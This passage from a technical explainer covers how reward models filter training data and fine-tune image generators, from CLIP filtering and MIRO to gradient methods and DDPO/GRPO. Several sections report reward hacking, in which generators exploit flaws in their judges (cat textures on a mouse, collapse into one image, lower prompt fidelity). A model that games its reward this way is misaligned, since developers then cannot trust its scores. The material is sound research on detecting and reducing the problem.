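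English captions passed 48% of the time, while no other common language exceeded about 35%. CLIP learned from English captions, so it can give accurate captions in other languages low similarity scores. Web addresses from non-Western countries also generally had lower pass rates. Stock photo sites had a pass rate of about 65%, perhaps because sellers describe their pictures carefully so that buyers can find them.

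To see how the filter treated images of people, the researchers ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face-recognition software and examined about 11,000 that contained exactly one face. Faces that the software labelled male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female. Because only about a quarter of these images passed, this made a male-labelled face about 15% more likely to get through. There were 42.1% more male-labelled than female-labelled faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already smaller.

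The pattern depends on which faces or captions are counted. Among under-20s, faces labelled female passed the filter more often than those labelled male, and captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time. Captions with LGBTQ+ terms had lower pass rates than those with most other identity terms. The software's labels are guesses, and Hong and colleagues caution that the differences may partly reflect which websites have good captions. The study therefore shows that the filter changed the mix of people in the data, but not that CLIP would treat two otherwise identical pictures differently. Separately, using a score to optimise images can change how a generator depicts people.

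### Whether filtering improves the generator

A skewed dataset might still produce a better generator, and the developers of YaART, an image generator from the Russian company Yandex, tested this with human judges. Kastryulin, Konev and colleagues (2024), in *YaART*, describe how they reduced a pool of 110 billion image–text pairs in stages:

1. They kept the top third by an image score that combined several learned predictors. They then removed sexual content, unusual sizes and shapes, and pictures with watermarks, blur, noise or heavy compression, and set further thresholds for aesthetics by hand.
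2. They kept English captions and trained a small language model on 4,800 hand-checked texts to clean captions and estimate their quality. At this point they had 2.3 billion pairs, which they still considered relatively poor.
3. People rated 66,000 of these pairs from 1 to 3 for attractiveness, relevance and how well the text described the picture. The developers fitted a classifier to the ratings, using 56 measurements of each pair: 38 of the text, 12 of the image and 6 versions of the CLIP score.
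4. They took the 300 million pairs that this classifier ranked highest, and added 30 million with plain backgrounds so that the generator would still learn to draw those.

The developers ranked these 330 million pairs either by the classifier or by an aesthetic score alone, and discarded more and more of the lowest-ranked ones. They trained a generator of the same size for the same number of steps on each remaining set. Crowd workers compared each generator's pictures with those from a generator trained on all 330 million pairs, looking first for defects, then at fit to the prompt, and last at beauty.

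The generator got worse as Kastryulin and colleagues filtered more strictly by aesthetics alone. The broader classifier gave its best results when they kept 10% of the data, or 33 million pairs, while keeping 1% did significant harm. The aesthetic filter probably hurt because of what it removed, such as plain pictures with accurate captions, rather than because it left fewer images. Kastryulin and colleagues suggest that it hurt because larger datasets may produce better generators, but in another of their experiments, smaller generators trained on a random sixteenth of the data, about 20 million pairs, did about as well as those trained on all of it.

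### Labelling images instead of discarding them

Filtering by a score threshold discards mediocre images, even though a generator could still learn about objects, layouts and words from them. Developers can instead keep these images and label them as mediocre during training. *Human Preference Score* (2023) describes an early version of this method for Stable Diffusion. The researchers scored generated images with a classifier trained on human choices, and used the scores to select preferred and non-preferred images for the same prompt. They added "Weird image." to the start of each non-preferred image's caption, mixed in real images, and fine-tuned the generator on the whole set. This trains the generator to associate the phrase with the kind of image that people reject.

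Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique, uses the marker at generation time. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction from the user's prompt and another from a negative prompt, here "Weird image." The sampler exaggerates the difference between the two, which steers the picture away from what the network learned to associate with the marker. Because the label has only two values, an image with only a wrong background receives the same marker as one with only a wrong face, if the classifier ranks both low.

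A more detailed label can separate such faults. *Multi-Reward as Condition for Instruction-Based Image Editing* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used examples that each consist of an original image, an instruction and an image edited by software. Many of the edits were wrong. In one, the instruction was to make a pair of glasses green, but they weren't green in the edited image. The researchers had GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM, score 20,000 examples from 0 to 5 on following the instruction, preserving the rest of the image and overall quality, and describe any faults in words. More than half of the examples scored below 5 on each of the three. The researchers then trained an editing model on all 20,000, with the scores and descriptions as extra inputs. When someone uses the model, it receives the highest scores and no description of faults. GPT-4o and human raters both judged it better than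 the same kind of model without these inputs. The human ratings are stronger evidence, because GPT-4o had also supplied the training labels.

### How MIRO uses seven scores

*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge et al., 2026) applied this idea to a text-to-image generator from the start of its training. The method has four steps.

Seven reward models score each of 16 million training images: the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, VQAScore, SciScore (which rates scientific accuracy) and a version of CLIP that accepts longer captions. Scoring all the images took 369 hours of computing on H100 GPUs, less than half of what it took to write new captions for them.

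**Binning.** The seven reward models use different scales, so the researchers sort each model's scores and divide them into bins that hold equal numbers of images. Each image receives a list of seven bin numbers, $\hat{s}$. A pretty picture with a wrong caption might fall in the top bin for aesthetics and a low bin for matching the caption.

**Training.** The generator learns by flow matching, with the bin numbers as an extra input alongside the caption $c$. If $x_t$ is the blend of picture $x$ and noise $\epsilon$ at time $t$, the loss is

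$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c, \hat{s}) - (x - \epsilon) \,\big\|^2$$

This is the ordinary flow-matching loss except for $\hat{s}$. It has no term that rewards higher scores. The generator learns to predict pictures whose scores match the bin number it receives.

**Generation.** The user's prompt goes in twice at each step, once with the highest bin for every reward, $\hat{s}^+$, and once with the lowest, $\hat{s}^-$. The sampler follows the combination

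$$\hat{v} = v_\theta(x_t, t, c, \hat{s}^+) + \omega\,\big[\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c, \hat{s}^+) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c, \hat{s}^-)\,\big]$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\omega = 0$, the generator imitates the training pictures in the top bins. Dufour and colleagues interpret larger values as sampling from

$$p_\omega(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c, \hat{s}^+) \left( \frac{p(\hat{s}^+ \mid x, c)}{p(\hat{s}^- \mid x, c)} \right)^{\omega}$$

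The fraction is large for pictures that are much more likely to belong in the top bins than the bottom bins. Guidance therefore favours pictures with exaggerated signs of a high score and brings back some of the optimisation that the training loss avoids.

The paper presents the method as a replacement for filtering, although some of the 16 million images had already been filtered, since they came from the LAION collection with a minimum aesthetic score of 6. It also argues that the method preserves the full variety of the data. This is true if users request bins in the same proportions as the training data, but a user who always requests the top bins gets a narrower range of images.

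### Whether several rewards prevent hacking

Dufour and colleagues trained versions of the same small, 0.36-billion-parameter generator on different sets of rewards. They report the rewards alongside scores on the GenEval benchmark, which can serve as a held-out test because it was not one of the seven rewards.

| Rewards given to the generator | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
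| None (baseline) | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Aesthetics only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| ImageReward only | 57 | 5.31 | 1.04 |
| SciScore only | 58 | 4.62 | 0.56 |
| All seven (MIRO) | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
| Six, without aesthetics | 63 | 5.05 | 1.03 |

The version that used only the aesthetic score shows that a reward model can make a generator worse at following prompts even without reinforcement learning. Its aesthetic score rose by almost 1.5 points, while its GenEval score dropped from 52 to 33. Its success rate fell from 94% to 74% even on prompts that asked for a single object, and from 49% to 24% on counting prompts. The guidance formula may explain why. Both predictions use the same prompt, so their difference contains only what separates high-scoring pictures from low-scoring ones. If the only score ignores the prompt, guidance makes the picture prettier without pushing it to follow the prompt.

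The table suggests that using several rewards reduces reward hacking but doesn't prevent it, as the paper claims it naturally does because the generator has to balance them. Adding the other six rewards repaired most of the damage from the aesthetic score and brought GenEval to 57, above the baseline. Removing the aesthetic score raised GenEval further, to 63, with almost no loss on ImageReward, so the aesthetic reward was still making the generator less faithful to its prompts.

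Which rewards are used also seems to matter more than how many. Each of the other six rewards, used alone, gave a GenEval score between 56 and 58, as good as all seven together. Leaving ImageReward out of the seven lowered the score to 51, slightly below the baseline.

Another version, trained partly on captions written by a VLM, shows the same conflict without retraining. With the highest target for every reward, it scored 67.7 on GenEval. Lowering only the aesthetic target, from 1 (the top bin) to 0.625, raised the GenEval score to 74.9 but reduced the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24. Similarly, in best-of-$n$ selection, choosing the best of 128 images by aesthetic score lowered GenEval from 68 to 63, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 75.

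GenEval does not measure beauty, so some users might accept a few more mistakes for a prettier picture. MIRO lets them make this choice when they generate the picture. It also lets a developer who suspects that one of the rewards is flawed turn it down and see what changes, but this works only for errors that the rewards do not share. At least four of the seven rewards are CLIP models or use CLIP's embeddings, so most of them could miss a defect that CLIP does not detect.

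### Filtering preference pairs

Reward models can also sort the human preferences from which a generator learns. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on preference pairs without using a reward model during training, but large sets of pairs contain many near-ties and careless labels. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ranked the pairs by a sum of three terms and kept the top 5,000 of 850,000 from the second version of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. For a prompt $c$ with winning image $x_w$ and losing image $x_l$, the sum is

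$$f = |\,r(c, x_w) - r(c, x_l)\,| + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log d(c)$$

The first term is the gap between the two images' PickScores. A wide gap usually means the images differ clearly, such as when only one contains a cat. The second term, $q(c)$, is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how clear and harmless the prompt is. The third term uses the distance $d(c)$ from the prompt to one of its nearest neighbours among the other prompts, which favours unusual prompts and keeps the selection varied.

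Pairs chosen only by the gap had an average prompt quality of 5.71, compared with 6.81 in the full dataset. Adding the second term with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised it to 7.84. The selection removes close calls, but the formula takes the absolute value of the gap, so a pair in which PickScore strongly favours the image that the person rejected ranks as high as one in which they agree.

Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on the 5,000 pairs and asked people to compare its images with those of a version trained on the full dataset. For overall quality, people preferred the filtered-data version 54.8% of the time and the full-data version 37.0%. Training took 18 GPU hours instead of 1,760. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of filtering, because the full-data version was a model that others had already released, trained with different settings. In tests with a smaller generator,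 a random selection of pairs gave worse results than the filtered one, so using less data does not explain the whole gain.

Filtering also reduced harmful output. The researchers generated 200 images from three prompts about women and girls that did not ask for anything harmful, and labelled the harmful images by hand. Compared with the original generator, training on the full dataset increased harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt, while training on the filtered pairs reduced them. Pick-a-Pic includes choices people made for sexual and violent prompts, and the generator trained on the full dataset learned from those too.

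### Sorting a robot's attempts into successes and failures

For some tasks, a judge only has to decide whether an attempt worked. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including stacking blocks, scooping peanuts into a bowl and drawing a circle. Real attempts take time because someone has to reset the table after each one, so the researchers also trained a video generator to predict what the cameras would show after each action. The robot's control network could then practise inside the predicted video, making 500 simulated attempts per task in each round.

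A VLM with four billion parameters sorted these attempts. The researchers first fine-tuned it on videos of real attempts labelled as successes or failures. They then showed it 16 frames from each new attempt and asked whether the robot had completed the instruction. The control network learned to imitate the attempts that the VLM labelled successful. False positives are harmful here because they train the robot to copy failures.

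Guo and colleagues checked the labels by judging 40 attempts by hand. The VLM's plain yes/no answer passed 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts kept for training would have been failures. The researchers then accepted an attempt only if the VLM assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced the false positives, though 40 attempts are too few for a precise error rate. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, but that matters less when more imagined attempts are easy to generate.

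The video can also be wrong. If the video generator shows a block landing in place when the real block would have fallen, even a perfect judge will label the attempt a success. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the video generator and compared the videos with what had really happened. After training on expert demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, the generator showed 11 of 20 real failures as successes. After it had also trained on the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones, it did so for only 1 of 20.

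With both corrections, the robot's average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds of training. A version that learned only from successful real attempts reached 75.2%, so the imagined attempts added 11.6 points. These rates come from trials on the physical robot, so errors in the VLM's labels could not inflate them.

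## Training a generator on the reward model's gradient

Sorting images uses only the reward model's score. Most reward models can also supply a gradient, which shows how the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. A developer can pass this gradient back through the generator and adjust its parameters so that its next pictures score higher. This takes far fewer pictures than methods that use only scores, but some changes made by following the gradient raise the score without improving the picture.

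### From pixels back to parameters

The gradient exists if every operation between the pixels and the score is differentiable. CLIP-based judges meet this condition, and so does a VLM that returns the probability of "Yes". A judge that outputs its verdict as text does not meet it, because choosing a word is a discrete step. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) mentions replacing such a reward with a differentiable surrogate as a workaround.

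Take a flow-matching generator that turns noise $x_0$ into a finished picture $x_N$ in $N$ steps of length $h$. Each step is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + h\, v_\theta(x_i, t_i, c)$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted velocity. Let $g_{i+1}$ be the gradient of the final score with respect to $x_{i+1}$. It has the same shape as the picture, and *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls it a "gradient image". For the finished picture it comes straight from the judge, $g_N = \nabla_x r(x_N, c)$. By the chain rule, the step's contribution to the parameter gradient is

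$$h \left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i, t_i, c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_{i+1}$$

and the gradient image for the step before it is

$$g_i = \left(I + h\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i, t_i, c)}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} g_{i+1}$$

The generator uses the same parameters at every step, so the full parameter gradient is the sum of the contributions from all $N$ steps.

Computing these derivatives requires the network's intermediate results, called activations, from every step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one picture at a time takes about 20 gigabytes of GPU memory, and that backpropagating through all 50 steps would take about a terabyte. They halved the terabyte with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains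 small matrices added to them. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest when needed, then reduced the memory to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the processing for each training step.

Besides the memory problem, the gradient image's magnitude can grow exponentially, because the second formula multiplies the image by a new matrix at every step. If each step increased the magnitude by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by about 117, and the earliest steps would dominate the update.

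### ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp

In 2023, three groups published methods for training Stable Diffusion on a judge's gradient. They made different choices about which steps receive it.

| Method | Steps that receive gradient | Picture that the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One step, chosen at random from the last 10 of 40 | A clean picture predicted from that step |
| DRaFT-$K$ | The last $K$ of 50 | The finished picture |
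| AlignProp | The last $K$ of 50, with a new random $K$ for each update | The finished picture |

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL (reward feedback learning) in the ImageReward project. They predicted the clean picture from each stage of denoising and scored the predictions. Scores were all low up to step 15 of 40, but after step 30 they generally separated good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the generator to a random late step without tracking gradients, predicts the clean picture from there, and backpropagates through that prediction alone. It also continues ordinary training on real pictures, to slow overfitting to the reward model. On prompts from real users, people preferred ReFL's pictures to the original generator's 58.8% of the time. The "Weird image" labelling method reached 55.2% in the same comparison.

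*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). The first version backpropagated through all 50 sampling steps, but backpropagating through only the last few gave better results and took less computation. The original generator's average HPSv2 score was 0.270. Training raised it to 0.303 with the gradient from all 50 steps, 0.343 with the last 10, 0.350 with the last 5 and 0.347 with only the last one. The gradient grew with the number of steps it passed through, and limiting its size helped the 50-step version considerably but made almost no difference to the one-step version.

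Training on the last step can change more than the finest details because all steps share the LoRA weights. What the generator learns at the last step therefore affects the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching the weights on for only part of the denoising. The pictures changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

DRaFT-LV, the most efficient version of DRaFT, reuses each finished picture. It adds a little noise to the picture, removes it in one step and scores the result. It repeats this with different noise and combines the gradients. With two repetitions, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation, and reached an HPSv2 score of 0.354. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, DRaFT raised scores more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues, which uses only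 scores.

When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient through every step, the generator collapsed within two passes over the training prompts and made the same picture whatever the prompt. Their method, AlignProp, instead draws $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update, which still lets the early steps learn. Early steps mostly set a picture's content, and late steps its fine detail. In a study with 500 responses per question, people preferred AlignProp to the original generator 79.2% of the time for image quality and 65.6% for fit to the prompt. Against ReFL, the figures were 71.2% and 65.0%. AlignProp reached a given human-preference score in 48 minutes, compared with about 23 hours for Black and colleagues' method on the same hardware.

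The three papers report conflicting results on which steps matter. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone very unstable, but Clark and colleagues found that it slightly outperformed ReFL. Prabhudesai and colleagues got a lower reward from training on the last step alone (2.91) than on the last 10 (3.14) or a random number of steps (3.30). *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Kim and Sim, gives yet another ranking. Kim and Sim reimplemented the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained with HPSv2 as the reward model. The average score on a later version of HPSv2 was 23.6 before training, 24.9 with AlignProp, 26.9 with DRaFT-LV and 35.0 with ReFL. They did not tune each method's settings, so this does not show that ReFL is the best of the three, but it suggests that the published rankings depend heavily on the implementation.

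### Later gradient methods

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have under a billion parameters, and some newer open generators have more than ten times as many. Methods published since 2023 are designed to carry the reward model's gradient back to the early denoising steps of these larger models without storing the whole denoising process in memory.

DRTune (2024) computes gradients at steps spread across the denoising process and treats the input to each step as a constant. LeapAlign (2026) replaces the many small steps with two long leaps and backpropagates through those. However, a long leap may end some distance from the generator's actual image, which makes the gradient unreliable.

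Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, address this with a method called FlowBP. It runs the generator normally and saves the half-finished picture and velocity at each step. It then reruns the network with gradients at a small set of steps, $A$, and uses the saved velocities for the rest. In the simplest version the parameter gradient is

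$$\sum_{i \in A} h \left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i, t_i, c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x_N, c)$$

This formula replaces every intermediate gradient image in the full chain rule with the one from the finished picture. No factors multiply from step to step, so the gradient cannot explode, and memory use depends only on the size of $A$. However, the formula ignores how a change at one step alters the network's predictions at later steps. Another version restores a single dependency of this kind. On three generators, including FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base, FlowBP's versions outperformed earlier gradient methods on most measures.

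*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) uses another method, Direct-Align, to reach the early steps. Direct-Align recovers the clean picture from a noisy one mainly by using the known noise, rather than the generator's prediction. It can recover the coarse structure from as early as the first 5% of the process, when ReFL's prediction would be too poor for the judge to score.

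Adjoint Matching changes the calculation and also the goal, treating fine-tuning as a control problem whose target is the original generator's distribution, reweighted towards high-reward pictures. This target keeps some of the original variety, whereas plain DRaFT has no term that limits how far the generator moves. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports comparable or better results with up to four times faster convergence.

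### Optimising the noise for one picture

The gradient can also improve a single picture without any training. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) keeps the generator fixed and changes the random noise it starts from. It uses existing generators that have been compressed to make a picture in one step, so the gradient passes through the network only once. This avoids the exploding gradients that a long chain of steps can cause. ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per picture, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods that optimised the noise of many-step generators.

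If $G$ is the generator, $\epsilon^k$ the noise after $k$ updates, and $r_j$ the $j$-th of several judges with weight $\lambda_j$, the update is

$$\epsilon^{k+1} = \epsilon^k + \eta\, \nabla_{\epsilon^k}\Big[K(\epsilon^k) + \sum_j \lambda_j\, r_j\big(G(\epsilon^k, c),\, c\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The term $K$ keeps the noise close to what the generator met in training:

$$K(\epsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\epsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon\|^2$$

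Here $d$ is the number of values in the noise. $K$ is largest when the length $\|\epsilon\|$ equals $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is close to the length of a typical random sample. For noise with 16,384 values, this is about 128. $K$ constrains only the length, so the optimiser can still arrange the values into patterns that random noise would almost never contain.

Eyring and colleagues used four reward models (HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP), updated the starting noise 50 times and kept the highest-scoring picture. SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, improved from 0.49 to 0.62 on GenEval, which uses an object detector that was not among the reward models. People preferred its optimised pictures to the originals up to 77% of the time. Pictures made from the same prompt but different starting noises also became less alike, possibly because each optimised noise had gained some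 structure of its own.

One comparison shows why Eyring and colleagues used several reward models. Optimising CLIP alone raised the average CLIP score from 0.362 to 0.483 and colour accuracy by 9.7 percentage points. Optimising all four reward models raised the CLIP score only to 0.437, but raised colour accuracy by 21.7 points. Eyring and colleagues stop after a limited number of updates because the best-scoring noise could produce a picture that exploits the reward models. Abdel Magid and colleagues later used ReNO to study how reward models change the people in a picture.

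### Directions that raise the score but not the quality

The gradient gives the small change to the current picture that would raise the reward model's score fastest. That change can improve the composition, but it can also add a faint pattern to which the reward model is unusually sensitive. Researchers call pictures altered in the second way adversarial examples, and first studied them in image classifiers.

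Such patterns work because a picture has so many values. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Suppose moving any one of them across its full range changes a judge's score by only 0.0002 points. Changing all of them by 1% of their range, each in the direction that raises the score, would then add about $786{,}432 \times 0.0002 \times 0.01 \approx 1.6$ points. That is a large gain on a scale from 1 to 10, but nobody would notice the change in any single pixel. A generator cannot set every pixel freely, but training can teach it to produce textures that have a similar effect.

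Clark and colleagues deliberately trained a generator to fool its reward model. They prompted Stable Diffusion for animals such as a mouse, and used as the reward an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The trained generator mostly kept the mouse's shape but gave it cat-like textures. The classifier evidently relied more on texture than on shape, and following its gradient led the generator to exploit this weakness without anyone specifying it.

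The choice of preference reward model also affects the style of a generator's pictures. Clark and colleagues trained separate generators on the same 45 animal prompts with different reward models, and the pictures looked quite different. HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photographic pictures. A generator trained on a mixture of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor sometimes added elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to only 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Much of the gain on either reward model may therefore be specific to that model, though people could also reasonably disagree about which style is better.

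With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the pictures also lost variety, improving at first and then collapsing into near-copies of one high-scoring image. The objective is to maximise the average score, with no term for variety, so a generator can do well by repeating one very high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues tried randomly switching off units of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the collapse occurred even with 95% of them off. They also added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

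### Gradients from a smoothed reward

Kim and Sim propose a remedy that does not require retraining the judge. They suspect that a judge is least reliable where its score is "sharp", meaning that a tiny change in the picture can greatly change the score. They therefore replace the score of a picture with the lowest score in its immediate neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x, c) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x + \delta, c) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x,c)}{\|\nabla_x r(x,c)\|},\; c\right)$$

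An image on a narrow spike loses most of its score because a small step in any of several directions leads off the spike, while an image on a broad plateau loses almost none. Finding the true minimum would be slow, so the approximation on the right uses a single step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

They apply the same idea to the generator's parameters. Each update has four steps:

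1. Generate a picture and compute the score's gradient with respect to both the picture and the generator's parameters.
2. Find the small change to the picture, and the small change to the parameters, that would lower the score fastest.
3. Generate the picture again from the same noise with the changed parameters, and add the change to the picture.
4. Compute the gradient of this worst-case score and use it to update the original parameters.

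To test the idea behind the method, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the sharpness of the score. As sharpness rose, PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. But they took these measurements throughout training, so other changes that accumulate over that time could produce the same correlations. PickScore and ImageReward are also only proxies for human judgement, and PickScore is a CLIP model like HPSv2.

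They then added smoothing to existing gradient methods. The table gives their results with DRTune on two larger generators.

| Generator | Version | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Original | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| | DRTune | 32.36 | 22.78 | 1.095 |
| | DRTune with smoothing | 33.74 | 22.94 | 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
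| | DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| | DRTune with smoothing | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

The training reward was HPSv2, so the last two columns are the better test. On Stable Diffusion 3, training without smoothing slightly lowered PickScore, a possible sign of reward hacking, and smoothing brought it back to almost exactly its starting value. On Stable Diffusion XL, training without smoothing raised all three scores, and smoothing raised them further.

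The largest gain came with AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where smoothing raised the HPSv2.1 score from 24.9 to 32.0. A generator that had been exploiting HPSv2.1 should already have scored high on it, so smoothing probably helped here by making the training itself work better. The supplement to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests the two changes separately. Either one alone produced most of AlignProp's gain, but with DRTune each alone slightly lowered PickScore.

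Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. The participants preferred the smoothed versions in 57% to 65% of comparisons for appearance and 57% to 68% for fit to the prompt, depending on the generator and training method. Kim and Sim describe the study as too small for firm conclusions.

Smoothing also cannot correct an error that extends over a wide range of pictures. The invented judge, for example, adds 15 points for every step of colour saturation. Replacing each picture's score with the lowest score within 0.1 steps would lower every score by 1.5 points. The slope would still be 15, so the smoothed gradient would push the generator towards neon colours as strongly as the original.

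## Training a generator on the scores of its own samples

A developer can train a generator using a judge that gives no usable gradient, such as one that writes its verdict in words or a program that counts the animals in a picture. The generator makes a batch of pictures, the judge scores them, and an update makes the random choices that produced the high-scoring pictures more likely. This usually takes many more pictures than following a gradient, but it works with any judge that returns a number.

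### Denoising as a series of decisions

Two groups developed this approach for text-to-image diffusion models at about the same time. Black and colleagues named their method DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same update and added a KL penalty. Both methods treat the generator as a policy whose action at step $i$ is to turn the partly denoised image $x_i$ into the next one, $x_{i+1}$. The only reward comes after the last of $N$ steps, when the reward model gives the finished image a score $r(x_N, c)$ for prompt $c$.

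A standard diffusion sampler draws each next picture from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_i, t_i, c),\; \sigma_i^2 I\big)$$

The network computes the mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler fixes the spread $\sigma_i$. The probability of a whole path $\tau$ from the starting noise $x_0$ to the finished picture $x_N$ is the product of the step probabilities:

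$$p_\theta(\tau \mid c) = p(x_0) \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, c)$$

The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(\tau \mid c)\, r(x_N, c)\, d\tau$. Its gradient follows from the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \ln p$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(x_N, c)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau \mid c)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_N, c) \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, c) \right]$$

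The formula has no term for the starting noise because the noise's distribution does not depend on $\theta$. It also contains no derivative of $r$, so the judge only has to return a number. Pinto and colleagues used the same rule, REINFORCE, to train object detectors.

For a bell-shaped step, the gradient inside the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, c) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} \left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} (x_{i+1} - \mu_\theta)$$

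A positive reward moves the mean towards the picture the sampler drew, and a negative reward moves it away. If all the rewards were positive, the mean would move towards every sampled picture, including the bad ones. Black and colleagues therefore subtract a running average of the rewards for the same prompt and divide by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for pictures that score above the prompt's average.

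Every step of a path receives the same advantage, even if only a few of the random draws made the picture good. The useful signal therefore appears only when averaged over many pictures. Black and colleagues generated 256 pictures for each round of training, with 50 denoising steps per picture.

### What judges without gradients make possible

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on rewards that the gradient methods could not have used directly. One was the size of the picture's JPEG file. For another, LLaVA, an open VLM, described each picture in a sentence, and a separate language measure compared the description with the prompt. The original generator never succeeded on one of the prompts, "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because the generator would have had no reward to learn from, but what it learned from easier prompts carried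 over to this one.

The pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Most pictures of animals doing human things in the generator's original training data may have been cartoons, or LLaVA may recognise the content of simple cartoons more easily. If the second reason is right, LLaVA's limitations influenced the style.

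A simpler alternative is to fine-tune the generator on its own pictures, giving more weight to those with high scores. Black and colleagues compared this method with DDPO on three tasks, and DDPO reached higher rewards on all of them for the same number of scored pictures. Fan and colleagues also found that online training, which keeps scoring new pictures as the generator changes, was generally better than fine-tuning on a fixed set of the original generator's pictures.

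### Comparing pictures in a group

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" since mid-2025 in research using it to generate images, video and other media. Two methods from May 2025 started much of this work. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to flow models for images, and *DanceGRPO* (2025) applied it to diffusion and flow models for images and video.

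Each round has four steps:

1. The generator makes a group of $G$ pictures for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues used 24.
2. The judge gives each picture $k$ a score $r_k$.
3. The program computes each picture's advantage from the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. The generator's parameters change so as to increase

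$$\frac{1}{GN} \sum_{k=1}^{G} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \min\!\Big(\rho_{k,i}\, A_k,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{k,i},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_k\Big)$$

usually minus a KL penalty. Here $\rho_{k,i}$ is the ratio between the probability of a denoising step under the current generator and its probability under the version that made the picture:

$$\rho_{k,i} = \frac{p_\theta(x_{k,i+1} \mid x_{k,i}, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{k,i+1} \mid x_{k,i}, c)}$$

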